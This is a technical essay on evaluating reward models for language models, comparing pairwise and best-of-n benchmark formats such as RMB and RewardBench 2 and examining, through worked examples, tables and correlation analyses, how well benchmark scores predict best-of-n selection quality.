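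**Focus**, with 495 items, uses LLMBar's method. A language model changes the prompt slightly, and responses to the changed version are the rejected ones. In one item, the user asks for the reasons for and against using the atomic bomb in 1945. The rejected responses are about the bomb's effects on international relations, its environmental damage and American public opinion. The researchers tested the method by hand but did not check every item.

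The variety of models matters because reward models tend to favour responses from the model, or model family, on which they were built. Malik and colleagues gave reward models responses from eight language models to 977 prompts and found that this preference was slight but statistically significant. A benchmark with too many chosen responses from one family could therefore favour reward models built on that family. The instruction-following items avoid this problem because all four responses in an item come from the same model.

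### Ties: several correct answers

The sixth domain, Ties, has 102 prompts that the researchers wrote with some help from AI models. Each has several correct answers, like the request to name a color of the rainbow. Malik and colleagues want a reward model to prefer every correct answer to every incorrect one, without strongly preferring one correct answer to another. The score is a weighted combination of two tests:

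1. every correct answer scores above every incorrect answer;
2. the gap between the correct and incorrect answers is larger than the gap between the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring correct answers.

Suppose there are only three correct candidates, red, green and violet, with scores of 3.0, 2.8 and 2.5, and the highest-scoring incorrect answer is brown, with 1.0. The reward model passes the first test because all the correct answers score above brown. It passes the second because the lowest correct answer is 1.5 above brown, which is more than the 0.5 range among the correct answers. If red scored 6.0, the model would still pass the first test but fail the second, because the range among the correct answers would be 3.5. If violet scored 0.8, the model would fail the first test because a correct answer would score below brown.

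The second test matters most when the scores will train a policy. GRPO encourages responses that score above the group's average and discourages those below it. If red scores 6.0, green 2.8, violet 2.5 and the fourth response 1.0, the average is 3.075, so training would make green and violet less likely even though both are correct. If red scores 3.0 instead, the average is 2.325 and training would encourage all three colours. Best-of-n sampling would return red, a correct answer, in both cases.

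### Testing generative judges

Judges in RMB compare responses in pairs, while judges in RewardBench 2 either pick the best of four responses or rate each one separately. Separate ratings also work for the Ties subset of RewardBench 2, which has more than four candidates and no single best one.

A judge's score can depend heavily on how researchers count ties. On RewardMATH, most judges outside the GPT-4 family scored close to zero, below the 10% expected from random choice. Kim and colleagues explain that these judges tended to give correct and incorrect solutions the same rating, and the benchmark counts a tie as a failure. Under Malik and colleagues' partial credit, a judge that gave all ten solutions the same rating would score 10%. Neither score would indicate a useful reward model, but zero wrongly suggests that the judge prefers incorrect solutions.

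A judge's score depends on the wording of its instructions as well as on the language model. Zhou and colleagues varied the instructions for six judges on RMB's helpfulness items. Adding a request to think step by step raised Llama 3.1 8B from 36.5% to 46.9%, but it changed the results of the larger Llama 3.1 70B by less than two points. A longer list of criteria, including accuracy, depth and creativity, lowered the scores of five of the six judges. Malik and colleagues add that the safety filters of commercial models may have blocked some requests in their Safety domain, in which case the scores partly reflect the filters.

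Some newer scalar models also compare candidates directly. *You Only Judge Once* (2026) presents a reward model that scores several responses in a single pass, for tasks with images and text. The paper reports the model's pairwise accuracy and how often it selects the top response.

### How the larger sets changed scores

RMB allows the closest comparison between pairs and best-of-n items, because both use the same prompts, language models and labels. The table gives results, as percentages, for eight of the 19 reward models that Zhou and colleagues tested.

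| Reward model | Type | Helpfulness, pairs | Helpfulness, best-of-n | Harmlessness, pairs | Harmlessness, best-of-n |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Judge | 81.5 | 63.9 | 81.4 | 68.2 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Judge | 83.8 | 70.5 | 76.4 | 51.8 |
| Eurus-RM-7B | Scalar | 81.8 | 67.9 | 69.3 | 54.3 |
| Starling-RM-34B | Scalar | 77.4 | 60.4 | 79.5 | 67.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Judge | 67.5 | 36.5 | 65.3 | 26.7 |
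| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | Scalar | 65.3 | 47.2 | 72.1 | 56.1 |
| Llama 2 70B Chat | Judge | 61.3 | 28.9 | 60.2 | 24.9 |
| Tulu-v2.5-13B | Scalar | 56.2 | 35.5 | 54.5 | 35.1 |

Zhou and colleagues report an average fall of 17.5%, which, judging by the individual scores, means percentage points. Relative to the pairwise scores, the fall is closer to a quarter. The standard deviation of the scores also rose, from 7.6 to 12.1 points for helpfulness and from 6.9 to 13.2 for harmlessness.

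Despite the wider spread, the reward models ranked in nearly the same order in both formats for helpfulness, with a rank correlation of 0.93. Someone choosing a reward model for helpfulness would have made much the same choice from the pairs. For harmlessness, the correlation was only 0.65, so the choice of format made more difference.

On average, judges lost more points than scalar models, 19.1 against 16.7 on helpfulness and 22.2 against 15.8 on harmlessness. Much of the difference on helpfulness comes from weak judges. Llama 2 70B Chat lost 32.4 points, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet lost 13.3 and GPT-4o lost 17.6, close to the scalar average. Llama 2 did better than the scalar Tulu model on pairs but worse on best-of-n items, on both helpfulness and harmlessness. One would expect this if a judge near the guessing level makes each comparison separately, as described earlier.

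Two judges from the Skywork critic series each have the same harmlessness score in both formats, 61.4% for the larger judge and 57.8% for the smaller. The two formats use different sets of items, so an error in the results seems more likely than two exact matches by chance. Zhou and colleagues instead take the matches as a sign of the critics' potential.

On average, reward models also score about 20 points lower on RewardBench 2 than on its predecessor, Malik and colleagues reported in 2025. But nearly everything else in the benchmark changed along with the format, so the drop can't be attributed to the format alone.

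| Reward model | Type | Average | Factuality | Precise instructions | Maths | Safety | Focus | Ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | Scalar | 84.1 | 84.6 | 66.3 | 77.6 | 96.7 | 98.4 | 81.2 |
| LMUnit-Qwen2.5-72B | Judge | 82.1 | 87.2 | 54.4 | 72.7 | 91.3 | 96.8 | 90.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Judge | 79.5 | 75.5 | 61.9 | 89.8 | 88.1 | 80.5 | 81.1 |
| Claude Opus 4 | Judge | 76.5 | 82.7 | 41.9 | 74.9 | 89.5 | 86.2 | 83.7 |
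| Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct-RM-RB2 | Scalar | 76.1 | 81.3 | 41.9 | 69.9 | 88.4 | 86.5 | 88.3 |

Even then, Safety and Focus left little room for improvement, while no model reached 70% on the instruction-following items, which have the same 25% chance level. The averages also hide large differences in ability, as Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 12 points above the overall leader on maths and 18 points below it on Focus.

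A rough calculation suggests that the change from pairs to sets of four could by itself explain much of the drop in scores between RewardBench and RewardBench 2. One of Malik and colleagues' own reward models scored 88.9% on RewardBench and 72.6% on RewardBench 2. If scores are normally distributed, a pairwise accuracy of 88.9% corresponds to about 76% on sets of four. Another of their models scored 83.7% and 68.5%, and the calculation gives 67% for the second figure. The new material may still be harder, since the calculation doesn't account for differences in difficulty between items or for the different rule used in Ties. But a 20-point drop is weak evidence that reward models are worse than people had thought.

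Familiarity with the old benchmark may have added to the fall for reward models from other developers. Their scores on the two versions agree less closely than those of Malik and colleagues' own models. Malik and colleagues see this as a possible sign that developers had tuned their models to the first version. In *reWordBench*, Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues also suspect that overfitting explains part of the recent progress on standard benchmarks.

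Some benchmark builders have kept pairs and changed the content instead. According to Malik and colleagues, RM-Bench varies the style and length of responses, reWordBench introduces typos and paraphrases, and M-RewardBench translates the material into other languages. All three start from RewardBench's prompts. Across 17 of Malik and colleagues' reward models, RewardBench 2 scores had a correlation of 0.96 with RM-Bench scores and 0.97 with scores on the original RewardBench. Three of the 17 are deliberately or unusually poor, which pushes both correlations up, but the correlations give little reason to think that sets of four rank reward models very differently from well-made pairs.

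## The argument that the test imitates real use

If sets of four and well-made pairs rank reward models in much the same order, the larger sets need another justification. Their proponents point to how developers use reward models. Zhou and colleagues argue that pairwise accuracy doesn't directly assess a reward model's role in alignment, the work of making language models behave as people want, because that role is to reward high-quality responses, not just to settle binary preferences. They took the idea for their test from best-of-n sampling. *RMGAP* (2026), a benchmark of how well reward models handle diverse preferences, follows their approach, with one chosen and three rejected responses. It presents best-of-n accuracy as a sign of how useful a reward model is for selecting responses when a language model answers a prompt.

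Malik and colleagues rely less on the test's resemblance to real use, since they say they use four candidates to lower the score that random guessing would get. But they also think a good benchmark should predict how a reward model performs in use, which would save developers from having to find out by experiment.

The argument has four premises:

1. In use, the reward model picks the top-scoring response from several candidates.
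2. The test requires the same operation.
3. The candidates in the test resemble those that the reward model meets in use.
4. The label "best" captures what a user loses when the reward model picks wrongly.

Zhou and colleagues argue that a reward model's test score predicts its performance in use, mainly because the test resembles real use. But whether the score predicts performance also depends on the candidate responses and on how serious mistakes are.

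### Picking the top candidate

The claim that the test imitates real use is true by definition for best-of-n sampling. Liu and colleagues describe this use of the reward model as reranking, as opposed to supplying a training objective.

The argument fits other uses less well. Zhou and colleagues start from the role of rewarding good responses, which covers nearly everything developers do with reward models, but their test is based on one method. A reward model that filters data or guides policy-gradient training does not pick a winner. One could limit the argument to best-of-n sampling and similar methods, or reply that a reward model needs to recognise good responses whatever its use. Malik and colleagues take roughly the second view of RLHF, calling good benchmark accuracy a prerequisite for it but not a guarantee. That view is reasonable, but it makes the test a minimum standard rather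 than an imitation of use.

Whether the test requires the same operation as real use depends on the kind of reward model. A scalar model scores each candidate, and the highest score wins, both in the test and in use. A pairwise judge compares two candidates at a time. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) describes a simple way to use one for best-of-n sampling. The system shuffles the candidates, compares the first two, and then compares each winner with the next candidate, which takes n − 1 comparisons. The best response may not face every other candidate. In a set of four, it has to win once if it comes last, twice if it comes third, and three times if it comes first or second.

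Suppose that the judge is right in 90% of comparisons involving the best response, and that its mistakes are independent. Averaged over the four positions, its chance of returning the best response is

(0.9 + 0.9² + 0.9³ + 0.9³) / 4 = 0.79

Under Zhou and colleagues' product rule, the same judge would pass 73% of the items. A judge that guesses would score 25% in use and 12.5% in the test. The test therefore understates how well pairwise judges would do in this kind of use, but not how well scalar models would.

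### What a perfect reward model proves

A mathematical result supports the argument. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* proves (Proposition 1) that a reward model with perfect accuracy is always optimal for best-of-n sampling. Perfect accuracy means ordering every pair of possible responses to a prompt as the ground truth reward does.

The proof is short. Take any n responses that the policy might produce. The reward model and the ground truth reward put them in the same order, so the response with the highest score also has the highest true quality. If y* is the selected response and r_G is the ground truth reward, then

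r_G(x, y*) = max r_G(x, y_i)

where the maximum runs over the n candidates. No other reward model can select anything better than the best response in the set. Since this is true of every possible set, it is also true of the average over all the sets that the policy might produce. The result holds for any policy and any n. (It does not carry over to policy-gradient training, where a perfectly accurate reward model can be a slow teacher.)

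So accuracy is at least a sensible goal for a reward model that will be used for best-of-n sampling. But the proposition requires perfect accuracy, and the best reward model in Malik and colleagues' results averaged 84.1%. Even a score of 100% would show only that a reward model had made no mistakes on the benchmark's items.

Developers usually have to choose between two imperfect reward models, and the proposition doesn't help them do so. Its proof requires the top-scoring response to be the best. When it isn't, the result depends on which sets the reward model gets wrong and which responses it picks instead.

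Suppose a prompt has 1,000 possible responses of different quality. One reward model ranks them perfectly, except that it puts the worst response first. It gets 999 of the 499,500 possible pairs wrong, an accuracy of 99.8%, but it returns the worst response whenever the policy produces it. A second reward model ranks them correctly except that it reverses the order within each consecutive block of ten. It gets 4,500 pairs wrong, more than four times as many, yet it never returns a response more than nine places below the best candidate. Sriraman and Block point out more generally that a small pairwise error does not guarantee a small regret, which is the loss in expected true quality.

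### Whose responses the reward model compares

*Latency-Aware Adaptive Best-of-N* (2026) defines best-of-n sampling as drawing all the candidates independently from one policy and choosing among them. In most items of the larger benchmarks, however, the candidates come from several language models. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026) studies both kinds of candidate set and notes that common practice is to draw repeatedly from a single model.

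The difference matters because responses from different models vary in fluency, layout and length as well as quality. An RMB item can include responses from both Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Vicuna 7B, a much weaker model. A reward model may be able to pick the better one from those features alone. Four responses from the same policy tend to share those features, so the reward model has to distinguish them by their content.

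Zhou and colleagues encountered a version of this problem when checking their benchmark against best-of-n sampling. They drew five responses per prompt, either all from one model or one each from five small models of similar ability. They did not build a mixed set from large models because they had noticed that reward models tended to favour responses from one particular model, which made the scores unreliable. The same tendency could affect a benchmark whose candidates come from fourteen models.

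Planted errors raise a related difficulty. Li, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling*, analyse reward models for image captions. They train these models to score a real caption above an edited copy, so "two brown horses beside a red fence" might become the same horses beside a blue fence. The edit keeps the author, style and length the same and changes only a fact. An idealised reward model trained in this way would score a response y as

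score = (1/β) × log(p(y) / q(y)) + constant

where p(y) is the probability that y is an original caption, q(y) is the probability that the editing process would produce it, and β is a fixed scaling factor. The score depends on how unlike an edit the response looks. As Li and colleagues point out, nothing in the formula measures how wrong a response is.

Two captions from a real policy may each contain mistakes that the editing process would never make. The formula would still rank them, but by the wrong quality. In Li and colleagues' experiments, all 540 training settings produced reward models at least 99.5% accurate on the kind of edits they had trained on. These models would all get nearly full marks on a test made entirely of such edits. Text benchmarks are less extreme. RewardBench 2, for example, mixes natural and planted errors in its factuality items.

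There are still practical reasons to mix sources. A public benchmark has to serve developers with many different policies, and no single policy could represent them all. Weak models and planted errors also supply wrong answers that a good policy would rarely produce. A benchmark can sometimes avoid mixing sources. In Malik and colleagues' instruction-following items, all four responses in each item come from the same model, though probably not the one that a given developer uses. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* warns that accuracy on stored responses can mislead when a policy's own responses differ substantially from them.

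Benchmark prompts have become more like those in real use. In best-of-n sampling, the reward model scores responses to whatever users ask, and both RMB and RewardBench 2 take most of their prompts from real conversations with chatbots.

### How many of the candidates are right

An ordinary test item has exactly one right answer. A policy produces a varying number. If it answers correctly with probability p, and its n responses are independent, the probability that exactly one is right is

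n × p × (1 − p)^(n−1)

If a policy is right half the time, 25% of sets of four answers (4 × 0.5 × 0.125) contain exactly one right answer. Another 6.25% contain no right answers, 6.25% contain only right answers, and the remaining 62.5% contain two or three. The table gives the figures for weaker and stronger policies.

| Policy's chance of a right answer | None right | Exactly one | Two or three | All four |
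|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 81.5% | 17.1% | 1.4% | 0.0% |
| 25% | 31.6% | 42.2% | 25.8% | 0.4% |
| 50% | 6.3% | 25.0% | 62.5% | 6.3% |
| 90% | 0.0% | 0.4% | 34.0% | 65.6% |

The share of sets with exactly one right answer is greatest when p is 1/n. For sets of four, that means a policy that is right a quarter of the time, and even then only 42% of sets match the test's format. When the policy is right 90% of the time, almost no sets match it.

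This matters because extra right answers help some reward models more than others. Suppose that one reward model scores right answers above every wrong answer if they take a familiar form, as half of them do, and below every wrong answer otherwise. A second reward model orders the candidates perfectly on half the prompts and exactly backwards on the rest. Both pass 50% of items with one right answer. When they choose from sets of four answers from a policy that is right half the time, the first returns a right answer in 69% of sets, because each additional right answer is another chance for the set to include one in a familiar form. The second returns a right answer in 50% of sets, which is no better than picking at random.

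The Ties domain in RewardBench 2 includes several right answers per prompt, but its standard for success is stricter than that of best-of-n sampling. In Ties, a reward model must score every right answer above every wrong one, whereas a best-of-n user only needs a right answer to score highest. The first reward model in the example would often fail in Ties and still be useful in practice.

A defender of the format could reply that sets with one right answer are the most informative. If all four responses are right or all four are wrong, the choice of reward model can't change whether the user gets a right answer, and with three right answers even a poor reward model will usually find one. This is a good reason to use sets with one right answer to measure a reward model's ability with few items. For the same reason, a score of 75% doesn't predict that users will get a right answer 75% of the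 time.

### When no candidate is good enough

Every test item includes a good response, so the test doesn't measure whether a reward model can detect when all the candidates are bad. In real use, hard prompts often produce only bad candidates, and ordinary best-of-n sampling then returns the least bad one.

Standard training gives a reward model no way to tell the difference, because it determines only the gaps between scores. Rho and Lee (2025), in *Best of mini-N in-loop Sampling*, propose different training data to fix this. Their labellers can pick one of the candidates or reject them all, a choice that economists call an outside option. The reward model gives rejection a fixed score of 0. If J candidates have scores R₁ to R_J, then

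P(the labeller picks candidate i) = e^(R_i) / (1 + e^(R₁) + … + e^(R_J))

The 1 in the denominator is e⁰, the term for rejection. Suppose two candidates score 2 and 1. The labeller picks the first with probability 67%, picks the second with probability 24% and rejects both with probability 9%. If they score −1 and −2 instead, the probabilities are 24%, 9% and 67%. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, the first candidate beats the second 73% of the time in both cases. With the outside option, a positive score means a labeller is more likely to accept a response than reject it.

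Rho and Lee tested the idea on a small language model that continued film reviews in a positive tone. A sentiment classifier stood in for the ground truth reward and supplied simulated labels. They counted false acceptances, meaning selected responses that had a positive score but were actually unacceptable. Across 1,000 prompts, false acceptances rose from 104 with one candidate to 210 with 32, even though the average quality of the selected responses also rose.

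Their explanation concerns prompts on which the policy rarely produces an acceptable response. If the current winner is bad, an extra bad candidate either leaves it in place or replaces it with another bad response that mistakenly received a higher score. More candidates bring more chances of a good response, but on hard prompts those chances are small.

Rho and Lee then had the system generate 16 candidates and stop if the best score passed a threshold of about 0.60. If it didn't, the system generated 16 more and applied a threshold of about 0.75. False acceptances fell to 63, and average quality fell only from 0.486 to 0.466 on a scale from −1 to 1. The experiment used one small model, simulated labellers and a single narrow idea of quality, so the effects may be quite different in other settings. Whatever their size, best-of-n accuracy doesn't measure whether a reward model can tell an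 acceptable response from the best of a bad set.

This is a fault in the test only if the system can do something other than return one of the candidates, such as generate more responses, decline to answer or, in Rho and Lee's example, pass a customer's question to a human agent. If the system must return a candidate, the least bad one is the correct choice.

### What a wrong pick costs

A test item counts any wrong pick as 0. Suppose that the best response in every set has a quality of 1, and that two reward models each pick it 75% of the time. When the first is wrong, it picks a response with a quality of 0.9. When the second is wrong, it picks one with a quality of 0.1. The expected quality of what users receive is

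- first reward model: 0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × 0.9 = 0.975
- second reward model: 0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.775

The two have the same test score, but the second loses nine times as much quality and would need an accuracy of just over 97% to match the first. Even if the first picked the wrong response every time and scored zero on the test, it would still deliver a quality of 0.9, and users would still be better off with it.

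The premise holds when the wrong responses are about equally bad. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* gives an example with four candidates of quality 0.90, 0.70, 0.69 and 0.68. Any wrong choice lowers quality by 0.20 to 0.22, so counting mistakes gives nearly the same result as measuring the loss. If the qualities were 0.90, 0.89, 0.70 and 0.10, a wrong choice could lower quality by as little as 0.01 or as much as 0.80.

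Maths problems and programs with tests are close to the first case, because a wrong answer is usually useless even if it is nearly right. Malik and colleagues' benchmark is also nearer to it because they preferred rejected responses that were identifiably wrong. RMB is further away, because it scores picking a response that GPT-4 rated half a point below the chosen one the same as picking one rated two points below. To reflect that difference, researchers could report each reward model's accuracy together with the average GPT-4 rating of the responses it selects.

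Sriraman and Block question whether measuring the loss makes sense. If people's comparisons are the only evidence of quality, responses may have an order but no meaningful scores like 0.9 and 0.1. One could then measure the win rate, which is how often the selected response beats an alternative. Wrong picks would still not all count the same, because the second-best of four responses beats two of the others and the worst beats none.

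### Which uses fit the premises

| Use | Picks the top candidate, as in the test | Meets similar candidates | Every wrong pick costs about the same |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-n sampling, right-or-wrong tasks | Yes | Only if the test's responses resemble the policy's | Yes |
| Best-of-n sampling, open-ended tasks | Yes | Only if the test's responses resemble the policy's | No |
| Rejection sampling, one response kept per prompt | Yes | Only if the test's responses resemble the policy's | Depends on the task |
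| Filtering by a threshold | No | Often a single response per prompt | No |
| Building pairs for DPO | In part, since it also picks a rejected response | Depends on who wrote the responses | No |
| Policy-gradient training | No | The policy's responses change during training | No |

The argument is strongest for best-of-n sampling on tasks with right and wrong answers, when the system must return a response. Pairwise judges fit a little less well than scalar models because the test combines their verdicts differently. On open-ended tasks, selection works the same way, but some mistakes matter more than others. Rejection sampling that keeps one response per prompt is similar to best-of-n sampling.

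When developers keep every response that scores above a threshold, they are using the reward model as a filter. *The Verification Horizon* (2026), which examines rewards for coding agents, recommends judging a filter by both the quality of what it keeps and how much it keeps. A very strict threshold may select excellent responses but leave too few to train on. A reward model that discards good responses therefore does harm, even if the response it ranks highest in each set is always correct.

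For training in which the scores themselves determine how the policy changes, *The Verification Horizon* calls for consistent rankings, measured by Kendall's tau, and for scores far enough apart to separate better responses from worse ones. Best-of-n accuracy measures neither the order of the lower candidates nor the distances between scores. The candidates also change during this kind of training, because the policy's responses change as it learns from the reward model.

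## Do scores predict how well a reward model selects answers?

To measure how much the differences between the test and real use matter, researchers score a group of reward models on a benchmark, let each one choose among a policy's responses, and check how good the chosen responses are. The correlation between the benchmark scores and the quality of the chosen responses shows how well the benchmark predicts selection. Pearson's correlation measures how close this relationship is to a straight line, and Spearman's compares only how the two measures rank the models. Both equal 1 for perfect agreement and are near 0 when the two measures are unrelated.

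A high correlation makes a benchmark useful for choosing a reward model. But the best-of-n format may not be the reason the correlation is high, because new benchmarks usually have new prompts, responses and labels as well as larger sets of candidates.

### RewardBench 2 and seven tasks

Malik and colleagues ran the largest test, with 113 reward models. For each prompt, each reward model chose from 16 responses written by the policy, Tulu 3 8B SFT, an open language model trained on example answers but not yet on preferences. The prompts came from seven standard tasks: GSM8K and MATH (maths), HumanEval+ (programming), PopQA (factual questions), IFEval (precise instructions), BIG-Bench Hard (reasoning) and AlpacaEval 2 (chat).

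The average result on these tasks had a Pearson correlation of 0.87 with the average score on RewardBench 2. A linear fit to the benchmark score therefore accounts for about three-quarters of the variation in results (0.87² ≈ 0.76). If the 113 reward models were independent, the 95% confidence interval for the correlation would be about 0.82 to 0.91. The real uncertainty is larger because many of the models share a base model or training data.

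Of the domains, Factuality had the strongest link with the results, perhaps because noticing a false statement helps with many kinds of task. Maths scores predicted results on the maths and programming tasks well. Focus and Ties scores were less predictive, which Malik and colleagues attribute to having no tasks that directly use those skills. Results on IFEval and PopQA were harder to predict, but they also had little connection with results on the other tasks.

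The researchers deliberately chose a weak policy. They also tried Tulu 3 8B, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct, but these models got so many of their 16 responses right that the choice of reward model made less difference, and results on different tasks stopped correlating even with one another. Dropping these policies was a sensible way to get a clear measurement. But developers often use best-of-n sampling to improve a policy that is already good, and for them the figure of 0.87 may be too optimistic.

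### Telling good reward models apart

A correlation also depends on how much the reward models differ. Malik and colleagues list best-of-n results and scores on several benchmarks for 17 of their own reward models, and the correlations in the table can be calculated from these figures. The three poor reward models scored 41.4, 22.1 and 6.1 on RewardBench 2. Two others were trained only on the Skywork data, a set of 80,000 comparisons known for producing high scores on existing benchmarks.

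| Benchmark | Format | All 17 | Without the three poor models | Also without the two Skywork-only models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench 2 | Mostly sets of four | 0.91 | 0.65 | 0.86 |
| RM-Bench | Pairs | 0.96 | 0.81 | 0.79 |
| RewardBench | Pairs | 0.95 | 0.43 | 0.80 |

Across all 17 reward models, scores on every benchmark correlate strongly with best-of-n performance. Much of this correlation comes from the three poor models, which any reasonable test would detect. Without them, the correlation for RewardBench falls by more than half, mostly because of the two Skywork-only models. These are among the five highest scorers on RewardBench but came twelfth and thirteenth of the remaining 14 in best-of-n sampling. Their ranks on RewardBench 2, sixth and seventh, are also too high, but by less.

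RM-Bench has no sets of four, yet it predicted selection at least as well as RewardBench 2. With only 14 reward models, the difference between 0.65 and 0.81 could easily be due to chance, since the 95% confidence interval for the lower figure alone is about 0.2 to 0.9. Still, these results show no advantage for the best-of-n format over good pairs.

RM-Bench takes its prompts from older tests of language models, which may partly explain how well its scores predict the results. Overlap with the seven tasks is clearest in the correctness benchmark by Frick and colleagues. Its correlation with the results is 0.85 for the same 14 reward models, but two of its five parts come from MATH and IFEval, which are also among the seven tasks.

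The benchmarks are more useful to a developer who only wants the best reward model. The same three reward models scored highest on all three benchmarks in the table, and they were also the three best at selecting answers. However, these three started from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, while the other 14 started from versions of Tulu, so the scores may largely reflect the better base model. Scores are less helpful for comparing lower-ranked models. One reward model scored 68.5 on RewardBench 2 and averaged 52.4 on the tasks, while another scored 58.9 and averaged 53.0.

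### The same material as pairs and as larger sets

Zhou and colleagues came closer to isolating the effect of the format, because RMB's pairs and best-of-n items come from the same rated responses. If one set predicts selection better than the other, the format is a likely reason.

The researchers had their reward models choose among five responses to each prompt and graded the choices on three outside tests. MixEval combines questions with known answers from 18 existing tasks, Arena-Hard consists of difficult requests, and AdvBench checks whether a language model resists attempts to make it produce harmful material. They matched policies to tests by difficulty, because responses to a test that was much too hard or too easy would have been indistinguishable.

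Zhou and colleagues report positive Spearman correlations between RMB scores and results across the tests and policies. Scores from the best-of-n set generally correlated better with the results than scores from the pairs, and RewardBench scores correlated poorly. They conclude that the best-of-n format may be a better way to evaluate reward models.

Their own scores suggest that its advantage was small. They left generative judges out of this check, partly because so many AI verdicts could compound the judges' biases. That apparently leaves the eight scalar models in their results. On helpfulness, the pairs and the best-of-n items rank these eight identically, except that Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B and InternLM2-7B-Reward swap third and fourth place. The two models' scores differ by only 0.1 percentage points in either format. On harmlessness, too, the only difference is a swap between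 third and fourth place.

A swap like this can't change a rank correlation much. For eight reward models, Spearman's correlation is

1 − 6 × Σd² / 504

where d is the difference between a reward model's place on the benchmark and its place in the results. Swapping two neighbours on the benchmark changes Σd² by twice the distance between their places in the results. That distance is at most seven, so the correlation changes by at most 6 × 14 / 504, or 0.17. If the two models also finish next to each other in the results, it changes by only 0.02. Any advantage of the best-of-n set over the pairs would therefore depend on the order of two reward models with nearly equal scores.

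For the comparison with RewardBench, Zhou and colleagues picked their scalar models partly for their performance on its leaderboard. This tends to narrow the range of RewardBench scores, which lowers their correlation with almost anything else. RMB also differs from RewardBench in its prompts, responses and labels, so its better result can't be credited to the format.

They also tried to improve the predictions by reducing the effect of doubtful labels. Two language models, each with about 70 billion parameters, judged every pair ten times, and pairs with more consistent verdicts received more weight. The correlations did not improve. On the helpfulness best-of-n items, the weights only reverse the order of the same two neighbours, so a large improvement was hardly possible. The researchers suspect that the weights also favoured easy comparisons, since verdicts are more consistent when the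 difference between two responses is obvious.

### A controlled experiment

*Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* removes many of these complications with a synthetic experiment. The researchers trained ten reward models from the same Llama 3 8B model and the same preference data, but reversed a different share of the labels for each one. Each reward model served in turn as the ground truth, with the other nine as imperfect approximations. This gave 90 combinations in which the true quality of every response was known.

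For each combination, they compared selection by the approximate reward model with selection by the ground truth itself:

share of possible gain = (quality with the reward model − starting quality) / (quality with the ground truth − starting quality)

All three qualities are average ground truth scores. If the policy's responses average 1.0 without selection, 3.0 when the ground truth selects them and 2.5 when the reward model does, the share of the possible gain is 1.5/2, or 75%. Dividing by the possible gain makes results easier to compare across the ten ground truths, which may use quite different scales.

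The researchers measured accuracy on RewardBench's pairs and used the same 2,733 distinct prompts for best-of-n sampling. The Spearman correlation between accuracy and the share of possible gain was 0.753 with best-of-n sampling and 0.610 when they trained the policy with PPO instead. They had expected best-of-n sampling to be more predictable because it changes the policy's output less.

The most accurate reward model had a mean reciprocal rank of 0.633 in best-of-n sampling, compared with about 0.31 for a reward model picked at random from the nine. Choosing the most accurate model was therefore much better than choosing at random, but that model often wasn't the best at selecting answers.

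Reward models with similar accuracy sometimes gave quite different results. A simple model of the errors shows why this is informative. Suppose that a reward model's score equals the true quality plus independent random noise, and that both follow normal distributions. If ρ is the correlation between score and true quality, then

pairwise accuracy = 1/2 + arcsin(ρ)/π

A reward model achieves a share ρ of the possible gain from best-of-n sampling, whatever n is. An accuracy of 75% would always mean a share of 71%, and an accuracy of 90% would always mean 95%, so two equally accurate reward models would achieve the same share.

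In the experiment they did differ, so their errors can't all have been independent noise of this kind. A reward model may consistently overrate certain responses, which are then selected repeatedly. As selection became more intense, true quality hardly fell with one ground truth, but with another it fell noticeably for nearly all the approximate reward models, including some with accuracy similar to those in the first case. Accuracy alone couldn't have revealed this difference.

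### Five responses instead of two

The same experiment provides the cleanest evidence on larger sets of candidates. The researchers prepared five responses to each prompt, used them to score reward models in several ways, and compared these measures with ordinary accuracy on two responses. The table gives each measure's Spearman correlation with the final results.

| Measure | Responses per prompt | Best-of-n sampling | PPO |
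|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 2 | 0.635 ± 0.039 | 0.642 ± 0.047 |
| Accuracy | 5 | 0.656 ± 0.015 | 0.671 ± 0.018 |
| Bo5, a best-of-five measure | 5 | 0.666 ± 0.020 | 0.670 ± 0.024 |
| Kendall's tau | 5 | 0.665 ± 0.016 | 0.686 ± 0.019 |
| Mean reciprocal rank | 5 | 0.650 ± 0.018 | 0.675 ± 0.022 |

Tests with five responses predicted results better than tests with two, but for best-of-n sampling the gain was only 0.02 to 0.03 and the margins overlap. Focusing on the top response brought no clear benefit. Kendall's tau, which uses the order of all five responses, did as well as the best-of-five measure even when the reward model had to pick a single response. None of these measures exactly matches the pass-or-fail rule of best-of-n classification, which requires only that the best response be identified. The best-of-five measure, for example, needs a ground truth score for every response.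 Still, if finding the top response were the key skill, the measures that emphasise it should have predicted results better.

Using five responses per prompt instead of two makes the test larger, so *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* repeats the comparison with an equal total number of responses. More responses per prompt were generally more useful than more prompts, though the advantage shrank as the test grew, possibly because the correlation was approaching the highest value that any measure of this sort could reach.

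Labels are often the larger expense. To compare tests with equal labelling budgets, the researchers simulated annotators who ranked responses by comparing two at a time and sometimes made mistakes. The annotators preferred the better response 73% of the time when the two differed by 0.5 in ground truth score, and 88% of the time when they differed by 1. Under these conditions, more responses per prompt still helped to predict best-of-n results, but when the budget was small the benefit soon faded as more were added. More responses per prompt gave no significant advantage for PPO.

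This supports using larger sets when extra responses and labels are easy to get, as they are for maths problems with known answers, but it gives much weaker support for scoring those sets by the all-or-nothing rule. A developer who has a full ranking of five responses would do at least as well with a measure that uses all of it.

### Which prompts and whose responses

The choice of prompts mattered far more than the number of responses. In *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, accuracy on maths pairs correlated at 0.61 with best-of-n results on maths prompts, while accuracy on chat, code or safety pairs correlated at only 0.24 to 0.34 with the same results. For code prompts, the best predictor was accuracy on code pairs, at 0.72. Rewording the prompts without changing their meaning had little effect on predictions of best-of-n results, so the kind of task seems to matter more than the exact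 wording.

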